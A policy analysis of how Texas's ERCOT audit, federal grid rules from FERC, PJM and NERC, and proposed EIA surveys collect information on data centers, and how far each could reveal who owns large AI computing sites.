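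The pause on approvals didn't apply to data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those that supply their own power off the grid, or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Abbott had said the pause was statewide because the PUCT's authority extends beyond ERCOT, but ERCOT audited only projects seeking to join its own grid. It also questioned only sites that weren't yet running, so the audit couldn't fill the gaps in what the state knows about existing data centers.

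### How ERCOT ran the audit

ERCOT divided the audit into two reviews. Both covered data centers and crypto mines among the large loads in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study. Only the second covered medium loads, which ERCOT defines as at least 25 MW and less than 75 MW.

| | Eligibility verification | Community impact review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Large loads of any kind in Batch Zero | Data centers and crypto mines: medium loads, and large loads in Batch Zero |
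| What ERCOT asks about | Land, equipment, contracts, customers and financial security | The governor's five categories |
| How ERCOT checks | Documents and some site visits | Analysis, with a consultant's help on some answers |
| What ERCOT planned for those who don't answer | Disqualification from Batch Zero | Identification in a confidential report |

Because the audit included medium loads, it was much more useful for finding AI sites than it would have been with Senate Bill 6's 75 MW threshold. Even a 25 MW site with recent chips could train a model covered by California's law.

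ERCOT avoided the mailing-list problem by sending its questions through the utilities, since every project in the queue already deals with a utility. It still had to ask the utilities first for updated information on medium loads, because its own data dated from April. The state could probably reach operating data centers the same way, by having utilities contact whoever pays the electricity bills, though a utility may not know which of its customers run data centers.

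To verify eligibility, ERCOT checked the sworn statements developers had made to get into Batch Zero. A developer that swore it had ordered equipment with a long lead time might have to produce purchase orders and delivery schedules. One that swore it controlled the land could show a deed, a lease or an option. ERCOT also planned to inspect some sites that wanted to start up before April 1, 2027.

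Two of the document requests on ERCOT's list could help identify who is behind a project. ERCOT might ask for an organizational chart and ownership documents if the project relied on a form signed by an affiliate. If a developer had sworn that it had a customer for the power, ERCOT might also ask for the binding contract, which could name a tenant but not necessarily the end user of the compute.

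A developer that gave materially false information or didn't respond would lose its place in Batch Zero. ERCOT first had to point out any inconsistency and give the developer a reasonable chance to explain it. That seems fair, since a project's plans can change for legitimate reasons between a July application and an October check.

The penalty for refusing to name an owner was less clear. Gibson Dunn describes answers to both sets of questions as mandatory, and the governor had threatened to deny connections. But ERCOT's August plan provided for disqualification only in the eligibility verification. For the community impact review, the only consequence it listed was that a confidential version of the report would identify projects that hadn't responded. Medium loads weren't part of Batch Zero, so they couldn't lose a place in it, and the pause didn't apply to them.

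ERCOT also left many of the largest requests out of the community impact review. It surveyed 433 data center projects, about 276 of which were large loads in Batch Zero if the number of medium loads was still close to April's 157. Most of the 362 large loads that hadn't qualified for Batch Zero in July evidently received no questions about their owners. ERCOT had some justification, because the governor's order concerned projects advancing through the process and these weren't. But many are probably speculative, and their owners' names would help show which requests duplicate one another.

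### The delay to Batch Zero

ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study on the day of the directive and postponed its August 7 deadline for classifying projects. Utilities received only conditional results in September and could not get final ones until the verification was done. Large loads other than data centers and crypto mines could still get approval to start up.

The audit changed the schedule more than the procedure. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that Chad Seely, ERCOT's senior vice president for regulatory policy, told the PUCT that ERCOT had already planned to verify Batch Zero applications over the following months. The directive required ERCOT to do this before any applicant could move forward. As of August, ERCOT hadn't asked to change its April 9, 2027, deadline for the study's results, though it said it might need to.

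The pause also delayed ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. ERCOT preferred to wait for verified projects because it expected them to make the forecast more accurate. If they do, a delay of a few months may be worthwhile, because much of the previous forecast came from projects that may never be built.

### Results by early December

ERCOT plans to file a report on each review by December 10, 2026, for the PUCT to discuss on December 17. As of December 6, neither the reports nor the response rate was public, so it is too early to say whether the threat of losing a connection got more developers to answer than the earlier surveys did, or what the reports will include about owners. ERCOT has promised "key takeaways" from the community impact review, which could mean totals without names.

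ERCOT separately asked developers for permission to publish their answers. By December 3, it had permission for only six of the 433 projects (1.4%), according to *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built* (Skinner, 2026). The original deadline was December 4, so some developers may not yet have decided. ERCOT extended the deadline to December 15 and will probably publish the information in January 2027.

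After developers raised security concerns, ERCOT also dropped its plan to publish each project's exact coordinates and will give only the county. That may still be enough to identify the site in a rural county with one proposed data center, but it would narrow the search very little in Dallas County.

*ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026) describes the information as water use, electricity demand and noise levels. It is unclear whether owners' names would be included. Even if they are, voluntary publication is a poor way to find hidden compute, because a developer with something to hide can decline, and a refusal doesn't attract suspicion when almost everyone declines.

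### Ownership checks for companies with foreign ties

Texas already requires some companies on its grid to attest to their ownership. The Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, passed in 2021 and amended in 2023 and 2025, restricts agreements that would give certain foreign-linked companies access to critical infrastructure. It applies to companies linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and the governor can add other countries. The link can be the citizenship of a company's owners, its corporate ownership or the location of its headquarters.

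ERCOT applies the law partly through a form for projects that want to connect. The applicant gives its name and request number, then checks one of two boxes under oath (ERCOT, 2025). The first box states that none of the law's criteria apply to the applicant or to anyone with an ownership interest in the project's land. Including landowners is useful because they may be separate from the developer, as in Abilene.

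ERCOT revised the ownership form in 2025. The old version did not let applicants state that an affiliate met the criteria but would have no access to the project, ERCOT's systems or confidential data. This was delaying new power plants, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), and suggests that the form was designed for generators. ERCOT uses a different term for data center developers, "Interconnecting Large Load Entity", in its sworn Batch Zero form (ERCOT, 2026). A data center that only draws power from the grid may therefore never have to complete the ownership form, although a power plant beside it might.

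The law also covers market participants, the companies registered to do business in ERCOT's market. They must give ERCOT a list of their affiliates and keep it current. In December 2025, ERCOT's *Confirm Market Participants' Affiliates and Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA) Attestation* (2025) told all of them to confirm the list and their compliance with the law by January 30, 2026. A data center that buys its power from a retailer normally isn't a market participant.

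As of July 2026, 107 active market participants had reported an affiliate that met the law's criteria, and all had attested that the affiliate couldn't access or control ERCOT's systems, according to *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)* (Seely, 2026). In testimony that April, Seely said ERCOT had found one participant out of compliance and terminated it. So ERCOT has acted on these checks, but its public figures don't show how often it has caught a false attestation.

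The law can reveal ties to a few listed countries, but it can't identify an unknown AI developer whose owners are American or whose investors come from a country that isn't listed. ERCOT's register of affiliates would be a better model for finding hidden compute. If Texas required the company behind every large load to file one and keep it current, ERCOT could match project companies with their parents and would notice when a site changed hands.

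### What the state knows and what the public knows

The audit gives ERCOT much more information about proposed data centers, but so far it has given the public almost none. The table shows what ERCOT and the public can each see about a project whose developer answered every question but hasn't agreed to publication.

| | ERCOT | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact site | Sometimes a deed, permit or announcement |
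| Power | Peak and annual forecast for the project | Regional totals |
| Owner | Ownership and controlling interests | Often only a project company |
| Tenant | A contract, if ERCOT asked for one | Company announcements and press reports |
| Water | Forecast for the project | Combined survey results |
| Public money | Incentives received or expected | Local agreements and a statewide total |
| Refusal to answer | The project's name | Possibly a total |

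ERCOT treats information about individual projects as private, and the PUCT has taken a similar position. When The Texas Tribune asked for the results of the voluntary water survey, the PUCT sought to withhold them and asked the attorney general for an opinion. Sierra Club's *Large Loads in Texas* (2026) says that the state's register of crypto mines has helped the PUCT and ERCOT, but that much of its content counts as trade secrets.

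With enough effort, residents can sometimes find a project anyway. Mason McCallister, a realtor in Bells, north of Dallas, saw survey markers near his home and heard a rumor about a data center. County agendas didn't mention one, and several local officials said they knew nothing. He searched property records, mapped the companies making deals with landowners, and found a power plant permit for a company that shared an address with Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure group. In March 2026, after months of searching, he drove 100 miles to a town hall about a different project and asked Black Mountain's chief executive, who confirmed that the company was exploring a data center near Bells. McCallister still knew only the developer's name, and a developer may not have a tenant at that stage.

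### Developers, legislators and consumer groups

At least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, publicly endorsed the audit within two weeks. Their support is easier to understand if they expected their answers to stay private. A developer risks little by telling ERCOT who owns a project, but publishing that information could alert its rivals and neighbors.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition says the main concern is competition, because technology for cooling and efficient power use can give a company an edge. He suggested that agencies combine and anonymize the answers, which would protect trade secrets and still help with water planning but would remove everything that identifies a builder. A cooling design may be valuable to a competitor, but it is harder to see how the owner's name reveals any technology. Google already publishes the water use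 of each of its data centers every year.

Legislators from both parties want more information. Charles Perry, a Republican state senator, rejected confidentiality for water use because "you're asking for a public resource." Senators discussed requiring a completed survey before a data center could connect to a water supply. That would give the water board a penalty comparable to ERCOT's, and it could apply even to sites that generate their own power, if they need water from a supplier. Democratic Representative Mary González said the state can't plan without knowing how much water and electricity data center companies will use.

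Abbott plans to ask the legislature, which meets in January 2027, to make data centers report their electricity and water use, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). The firm's summary of his plans doesn't mention regular reports on ownership. Without such reports, the audit's answers will go out of date as developers sell projects and sign new tenants.

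Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, wanted a special session to regulate data centers sooner. She took the companies' support as a sign that "the rules were written for them, not for Texans." Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, called the audit and the endorsements "performative." Some of ERCOT's demands had substance, since a developer can't easily fake a purchase order or a half-built substation. But the audit may do little for residents if they can't see the developers' answers.

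Local governments have complained too, and at least 34 counties have formally asked the state to make more information available, according to a tracker kept by the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanner Crutcher, the top elected official in Delta County, objects that counties feel they have to offer tax breaks to get details from developers. Adrian Shelley, director of Public Citizen's Texas office, argues that opposition to data centers has made secrecy worse, because residents organize sooner once they know a project is a data center. If he is right, developers will keep refusing to publish details voluntarily as long as data centers are unpopular.

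## Federal grid rules and the registration of large loads

Texas could order developers to name their owners because states regulate retail electricity customers. Federal regulators mostly have to work through the companies that carry power to those customers, and have pushed grid operators to collect and publish more data on large loads, mainly totals and costs. A separate plan would put large computing sites on a national register, but it still needs FERC's approval.

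### Where federal authority stops

FERC reviews each grid operator's tariff, the rulebook that sets the prices and terms of transmission service. It can order changes if the tariff isn't "just and reasonable." States decide who may sell power to a data center and on what terms, and they oversee its siting and construction.

A large data center falls partly under federal and partly under state authority, because serving it may require new high-voltage lines, whose cost goes into transmission rates. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which concerns PJM, FERC claims exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study the need for those lines.

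The applicant in such a study is usually a utility, which requests transmission service on the data center's behalf. A data center can apply directly only where state law or the utility lets retail customers buy transmission separately from power. So a federal application process could collect a lot of information about a site without the data center company being the applicant.

### From the October proposal to the June orders

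Energy Secretary Chris Wright's October 2025 proposal would have gone further. Wright argued that connecting a large load to the transmission system is a federal matter, as connecting a power plant already is, and asked FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements. According to FERC, he also asked whether operators of large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and whether those willing to cut their demand could get a study within 60 days.

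On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to six grid operators instead of writing a national rule. The orders went to PJM and the operators for California, New England, New York, the Midwest (MISO) and the central states (SPP). Together, the six serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load. Each had to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, think this approach will hold up better than a national rule if states challenge it, because FERC already regulates all six operators.

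The orders also suggest a threshold of 50 MW, enough for about 28,000 H100s, instead of 20 MW, enough for about 11,000. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

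SPP already had rules of the kind FERC wanted. Since January 2026, its definition of a large load has covered new sites and expansions of at least 50 MW, or at least 10 MW if they connect at 69 kilovolts (kV) or less. The company serving the site must register it and send SPP live data on the site's demand. The 10 MW threshold covers some sites that would otherwise be hard to find, but only those on lower-voltage lines.

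### What the PJM order asks for

PJM has no queue for large loads and relies on utilities to report the ones they expect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Twelve utilities presented their projects in September. Requests to connect go to local transmission owners, which have their own procedures.

The June order makes only preliminary findings. It asks PJM either to explain why its tariff is reasonable without the provisions below or to propose provisions of its own.

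| Topic | What FERC suggested for PJM |
|---|---|
| Sites covered | New commercial or industrial customers with a peak of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kV and not co-located with a power plant |
| Application data | Information about the characteristics of the load |
| Duplicate requests | Disclosure to PJM of substantially similar pending requests for the same customer |
| Speculative requests | A non-refundable fee, with milestones or financial commitments that increase at each stage |
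| Operation | Hourly forecasts, live data and equipment to monitor rapid changes in demand |
| Public posting | Total proposed load for the region and each pricing zone, plus the upgrades needed for each request and their estimated cost |

The order doesn't list owners, tenants or end users among the application data. PJM could try to ask for this information, but FERC wants more data mostly to keep the grid stable, and an engineer can model a site's effect on the grid without knowing whose AI models are trained there.

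The clause on duplicates resembles the one in Texas, and FERC cites ERCOT's version as a precedent. PJM's could be more useful because its region includes all or part of 13 states, so the clause would cover a developer that applied in both Ohio and Virginia. FERC doesn't say whether applicants would also have to disclose requests outside PJM. As with the Texas clause, a developer might avoid disclosure by using a different company for each site. A utility may also not know what its customer has requested from other utilities.

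Some commenters had asked for much more openness. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents residential customers, told FERC that consumers and state officials "have a right to know which entities are seeking large-load interconnections". FERC quoted this in support of greater transparency but suggested publishing only the total proposed load in each pricing zone. A zone typically covers a utility's whole territory, so the totals would do little to help anyone locate a site.

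The list of upgrades could reveal more, because FERC suggested posting the upgrades for each request by type of equipment. An entry for a new substation and a high-voltage line would suggest a very large project, and local planning documents might show where the substation is going. An outsider could then search nearby deeds and permits, as with the Medina County project in Texas. But FERC also told PJM to consider how to address confidentiality concerns, so the published list might leave out the details needed for such a search.

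The monitoring equipment could be the most useful part of the order for anyone trying to tell what a site does. FERC's example is a phasor measurement unit, which typically takes 30 or more readings a second. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built to recognize AI training needs only two readings a second. If PJM installed these units at data centers and kept the data, it would have recordings detailed enough to test the method on real sites. FERC wants the equipment for reliability, though, and nothing in the order concerns using it to identify AI training.

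### PJM's reply and the limits of federal power

FERC gave the grid operators 60 days to respond and offered to pause the deadline for up to 90 more. PJM filed its reply on November 16, at the end of the longest period allowed. Five operators had submitted major tariff changes by November 19 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Besides PJM's plan, the filings covered flexible loads, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own power supply (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

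PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together and cut the process from two years to one. Developers would have to show they are ready and commit money earlier than they do now. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), states and utilities would get a clear view of the costs data centers cause. The summary doesn't mention naming customers. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

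If FERC approves the plan, PJM would in effect get the queue of large loads that it now lacks. It could then compare requests from different utilities and look for duplicates itself. Some large customers dislike the idea. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that a combined "mega queue" would delay both power plants and customers.

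On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal that would have let PJM cut power to large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC said the proposal intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Asking a customer for its owner's name is much less intrusive than cutting off its power, but a state could still object if the question had little to do with transmission.

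In an October filing, the Energy Department proposed another kind of record, which would track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled." The department said this could help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). It would also show what share of requests become working sites. Outsiders can now put only rough bounds on that share, even in Texas.

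### Data centers beside power plants

FERC dealt with co-location in PJM separately, finding on December 18, 2025, that PJM's tariff was too unclear about the requirements for a power plant and a data center that share a connection point. It told PJM to offer services that reflect how much such a data center actually uses the grid.

The data center's supplier, or the data center itself where it is allowed to apply, must choose one of these:

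- full network service, with an interim version that PJM can interrupt while it builds upgrades
- firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts
- non-firm service up to a fixed number of megawatts, which PJM can interrupt

Someone must take transmission service for a co-located data center even if it plans to draw nothing from the grid, in which case the amount is 0 MW. This gives PJM a record of a site that might otherwise have looked like part of the power plant. If the site takes the interim service or either of the capped ones, it also needs equipment that keeps its draw within the limit.

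PJM must therefore learn mainly how much grid power the data center may take and on what terms. FERC's June summary of the order lists no requirement to name the data center's owner, tenant or end user. The amount of grid power can also understate the data center's size. If the imaginary 300 MW data center got 250 MW from the plant next door and contracted for 50 MW from the grid, an analyst who treated the 50 MW as its full size would underestimate its number of chips by a factor of six.

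Power plants have other duties. The first changes PJM had to file covered matters such as how a plant could connect early or request less than its full capacity, according to FERC (2026). JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in its Tariff* explains that FERC's December order also required PJM to reform its rules on behind-the-meter generation for customers above a certain size. In June FERC revised part of the order, rejected part of PJM's response and asked for another filing, so the details are still changing.

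### NERC's alerts and the proposed register

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision. The standards bind only companies on its register, such as utilities, grid operators and owners of power plants. Data centers have not been on the register because they are electricity customers.

NERC wants to change this because many data centers can switch to backup generators at once when the voltage dips, suddenly leaving the grid with more power than it needs. NERC first issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended better studies of large loads, then issued a stronger Level 3 alert in 2026. Companies already on the register had to acknowledge the second alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks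 to Planning Obligations* (2026).

The Level 3 alert covers computer models of the sites, equipment that records faults, testing before startup, and protection and control systems (NERC, 2026). It doesn't bind data centers directly, but a utility can't model a data center well without information from the data center's operator. Utilities therefore had a reason to ask operators for technical details before any data center had to register.

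On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity". The draft covered loads of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* says these would be mainly data centers and cryptocurrency mines. As written, the draft would also cover a 20 MW factory with a large server room, so the register would include some sites that do not run AI.

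MISO's proposed definition is narrower. It would classify a site above 50 MW as a computational load only if information technology made up at least 25 MW of its demand, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). That would exclude most factories but miss many of the smaller data centers that NERC's draft would cover.

On July 16, FERC (2026) made NERC's timetable binding by ordering it to file at least one reliability standard for computational loads, and criteria for registering them, by December 31. In August, NERC (2026) revised its draft to replace the single category with two, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each filed proposals on computational loads with FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require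 data centers to stay connected through certain disturbances.

Listing owners and operators separately on the register could help identify who is behind a site, but much depends on which assets a company must own to count as the owner. In Abilene, the owner could be the joint venture that owns the buildings or Oracle, which buys the chips. OpenAI is only a tenant, so it probably wouldn't have to register.

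Companies would have a strong reason to comply. Federal law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation of a reliability standard, compared with a maximum of $500 for ignoring the Texas water survey.

### Names, technical data and critical infrastructure

NERC already publishes its register, which lists companies by name, region and function. If it lists data centers the same way, anyone could look up their registered owners and operators. That would be the first national public list of companies with large computing loads, and it would include Texas.

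The current list doesn't give each company's sites or their megawatts. A company that owns ten data centers in a region might appear only once, or ten times under unfamiliar names if it has a separate company for each site. An outsider would still need deeds, permits or satellite images to connect a name to a building.

Judging by the alert, owners and operators may have to provide models, fault recordings and test results, but this technical data would probably stay confidential. Federal rules protect critical energy infrastructure information, detailed engineering or design information that could help someone plan an attack on the grid. FERC can withhold it from public records requests, though a researcher with a good reason can ask for access and sign a nondisclosure agreement. NERC has its own confidentiality rules and, as a private body, isn't subject to the federal Freedom of Information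 Act.

The definition of this protected information excludes details that give only the general location of infrastructure, so security rules don't obviously prevent NERC from publishing an operator's name and county. It is less clear whether they allow NERC to publish megawatts, though grid operators already do so for planned power plants. A company could still argue that the information was commercially sensitive.

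### Which sites remain uncovered

The table applies the three tests to the federal rules. The first row shows the result if PJM adopts FERC's suggestions, and the last is based on the size thresholds in NERC's April draft, which may have changed since.

| Rule | Coverage | Identity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order to PJM | New sites of at least 50 MW | Usually the utility as applicant; PJM could ask for more | Totals by zone, with upgrades and costs for each request |
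| December order on co-location | Data centers that share a connection point with a power plant in PJM | Whoever takes transmission service | No list of sites required in FERC's summary |
| NERC register | Computing sites of at least 20 MW | Owner and operator | Probably company names, without sites |

The June orders don't cover more than a third of the country's electricity load, including the ERCOT region, most of the Southeast and much of the West outside California. Atlanta and Phoenix, two of the largest data center markets, are in these areas. For most sites there, the local utility and the state will hold the best records until NERC's register takes effect. The register would cover every state except Alaska and Hawaii, where federal reliability standards don't apply.

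FERC's suggested definition for PJM also covers only new customers, so an existing data center could add 100 MW without counting as a large load unless PJM included expansions, as SPP does. A new 49 MW site full of Rubin chips would not count either, though it could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision, more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. NERC's draft would include that site, but not a 19 MW one.

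A developer could stay below either threshold by splitting its computing between sites. It could also avoid the voltage tests by connecting to lower-voltage lines, though these can rarely carry enough power for a very large site. An off-grid site would probably avoid all of these rules, since it doesn't use the transmission system they protect.

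## Federal energy surveys of data centers

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, can survey data centers directly rather than through utilities or grid operators, including those with no grid connection. In November 2026 it proposed an annual survey of every American data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, a much lower threshold than any in the Texas or federal grid rules. But EIA plans to publish only totals, and its last attempt to compel answers from one kind of data center led to a lawsuit.

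### Whom EIA can question

The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 gave EIA its mission of gathering and publishing energy data (EIA, 2026). The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets the agency compel answers, and Senator Warren's office (2026) cites it as explicit authority to demand data from large electricity users. The 1974 act applies to anyone who owns or operates a facility and engages in energy supply or "major energy consumption". A company that ignores a mandatory EIA form risks civil penalties of more than $10,000 a day.

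The owner or operator of a 300 MW data center clearly fits that description, but a tenant may not. OpenAI rents computing power in Abilene but arguably neither owns nor operates the site, so EIA might have to ask Crusoe or Oracle about it.

EIA also needs a sampling frame, a list of everyone it might survey. Power plants and utilities are easy to list because they already deal with regulators. Data centers are harder to list, and Texas had no complete mailing list for its own surveys. For finding hidden compute, a complete list matters more than the size of the penalty, because a company that never receives a form is unlikely to be penalized for not responding.

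Utilities could help EIA build the list. They already report their sales and prices to EIA every year on Form EIA-861, but by broad customer class, so a data center is usually counted in the commercial or industrial total. Congress passed a bipartisan bill on December 1, 2026, that would require EIA to revise the form to cover computing sites, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. If utilities had to report each site, EIA could use their reports to check its own list for omissions.

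### How a new form gets approved

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency first publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the form to OMB and publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment. An approved form carries a control number, and the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a form without a valid number.

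Many of these notices attract little attention. One in the Federal Register's *Energy Information Administration* list says that EIA received no comments on its first notice, from December 2025. A survey of data centers will presumably attract more comments.

EIA can test questions sooner under a generic clearance, a standing approval for small trials, but companies may then refuse to answer. It can also request emergency approval, which lasts up to 180 days, if the normal procedure would probably cause public harm. OMB gave EIA emergency approval in February 2026 for a report on states' air permits for generators, and by early March EIA was proposing to extend it for three years.

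### Who can see the answers

EIA treats answers in different ways depending on the form, and sometimes on the question.

| Treatment | Who can see one company's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A utility's yearly electricity sales |
| Protected business information | EIA, and other federal agencies that request it for official use | Fuel costs at some power plants |
| Statistical use only | EIA and people it approves under strict conditions | The proposed data center survey |

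The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 sets the strictest rules for handling survey answers. EIA can use answers collected under this law only for statistics. An employee who reveals one company's data faces up to five years in prison, and nobody can get the data with a public records request.

The law also keeps the data from the rest of the government, so a regulator can't use a company's answers to investigate it. If the United States joined an agreement to limit AI development, the officials enforcing it couldn't search EIA's files for undeclared data centers, and EIA couldn't tell them about any it knew of, unless Congress changed the law.

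Companies are more likely to answer a survey honestly if they know their answers can't lead to a fine or reach a competitor. An operator hiding a data center might still lie, but most operators have nothing to hide except commercial details.

Outside researchers may get limited access to EIA's confidential data. In February 2026, the agency sought approval for the security requirements that applicants would have to meet (EIA, 2026). An approved researcher could study how power use varies between sites, but couldn't publish a list of the sites.

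### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines

In early 2024, EIA first tried to conduct a national survey of one type of data center, cryptocurrency mines. It had identified 137 of them in the United States and estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. The width of that range shows how little EIA could determine without asking the miners.

The survey called for monthly responses from cryptocurrency mines for six months. The form covered each mine's location, electricity supplier, consumption, peak demand, machines and total hash rate, the speed at which the machines perform mining calculations. A similar form for AI would collect the number of chips at each site and the operations they can perform, which would remove most of the uncertainty in estimating a site's computing capacity from its megawatts.

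OMB granted EIA emergency approval for the mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. EIA had argued that the price of bitcoin had risen about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that a cold snap had strained the grid.

Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company with large sites in Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued in federal court in Waco on February 22. They claimed that the survey was rushed and invasive, as Kearney recalled in a 2026 Reuters story. The judge blocked the survey the next day with a temporary restraining order. He found that the miners would probably show that EIA's evidence fell far short of an emergency. He also accepted that having to reveal confidential business information could do them lasting harm.

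EIA settled the lawsuit within about a week. It dropped the emergency survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had already received, and paid about $2,200 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs. If it wanted to try the survey again, it would publish an ordinary notice and take comments for 60 days.

The case was about whether EIA could skip the usual steps, and the judge never ruled that EIA lacked the power to question miners. It is therefore a weak precedent against a survey that follows those steps. By skipping them, EIA lost both the survey and its data, and two years later it still said it knew little about data centers.

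### The 2026 pilots

EIA was more cautious with data centers in general. On March 25, 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, using online forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies operating data centers in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. A company with 20 data centers could therefore satisfy the request by reporting on one, and a company that did not want to disclose a particular site could presumably report on a different one.

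The questionnaires covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the topics included power generated on site, the type of data center, its floor area and year of construction, and its power usage effectiveness. Each company would get only some of the questions, depending on the site's location, to limit the work involved.

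Answers to these questions would let analysts replace most of the assumptions in the formula for the number of chips with measured values for a site's yearly consumption, power usage effectiveness and server power. Questions about on-site generation would also cover electricity that never passes through the utility's meter.

EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, called the work "a data exploration exercise". The letter describes the pilots as a way to find out which questions produce good data. EIA could publish reports based on the answers, but not as official statistics.

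EIA asked companies to respond to the first pilots by May. It planned a second round with a refined questionnaire in at least three more states, and expected to finish both rounds by September 30. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results by late November. Without a response rate, it is hard to know whether companies cooperated, but the weak response to Texas's voluntary survey that spring gives some reason to doubt that they did.

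### From a promise to a proposal

Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had asked EIA in March for a mandatory annual survey. Abbey replied that EIA "currently" planned to develop one after the pilots. The senators announced this as a victory in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), published by Warren's office, although EIA had only described a plan. In the same week, TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) noted that EIA had not published a national timeline or a way to enforce the survey.

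On November 27, EIA formally proposed an annual survey of data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. It would use a new form, Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking just under nine hours. At EIA's hourly rate, each response would cost about $830, a small amount for a company that spends millions of dollars a year on electricity.

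A site with one megawatt of computing equipment can run about 670 H100s. Even with Rubin chips running at 8-bit precision, it would need around a year to perform the 10^26 operations that California uses to define a frontier model. The one-megawatt threshold would therefore cover almost any single site capable of training one. By comparison, NERC's proposed reliability standard for computing loads would apply to data centers of at least 50 MW supplied at 100 kilovolts or more, according to 商傳媒.

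EIA also bases its threshold on the equipment inside the building, so Form EIA-872 would cover a data center that meets the threshold even if it generates all its own electricity. This makes the form, as written, the broadest of the American rules.

Whether the survey would be as broad in practice depends on EIA's list of data centers. Public Citizen counts 605 data centers in Texas, which would be 43% of the 1,400 responses EIA expects nationwide. Many of those 605 may be smaller than 1 MW, and EIA may let a company combine several buildings, but EIA's list may also miss many sites.

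Voltgrid News reports that the notice leaves unclear whether companies would have to answer. The promise to the senators suggests that they would. But EIA describes the survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and building owners can decline to take part in its long-running survey of commercial buildings. In that survey, EIA can require the buildings' energy suppliers to provide the missing figures, but this wouldn't work for a site that supplies its own energy. If the final form is voluntary, an operator with something to hide can leave it blank.

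Comments on the proposal close on January 26, 2027. EIA then has to publish its second notice and wait for OMB's decision. For a new annual survey of manufacturers, EIA published *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* in February 2026 and a further notice in May. At a similar pace, the data center form would be unlikely to reach companies before the spring of 2027. It would cover the previous year, so a data center that opens in January 2027 wouldn't have to report until 2028. The survey also wouldn't cover projects still waiting for a connection.

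### Tenants and totals

EIA intends to collect data on "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice, so it is unclear whether EIA will ask about tenants. It has little reason to, since the survey's purpose is to measure energy use.

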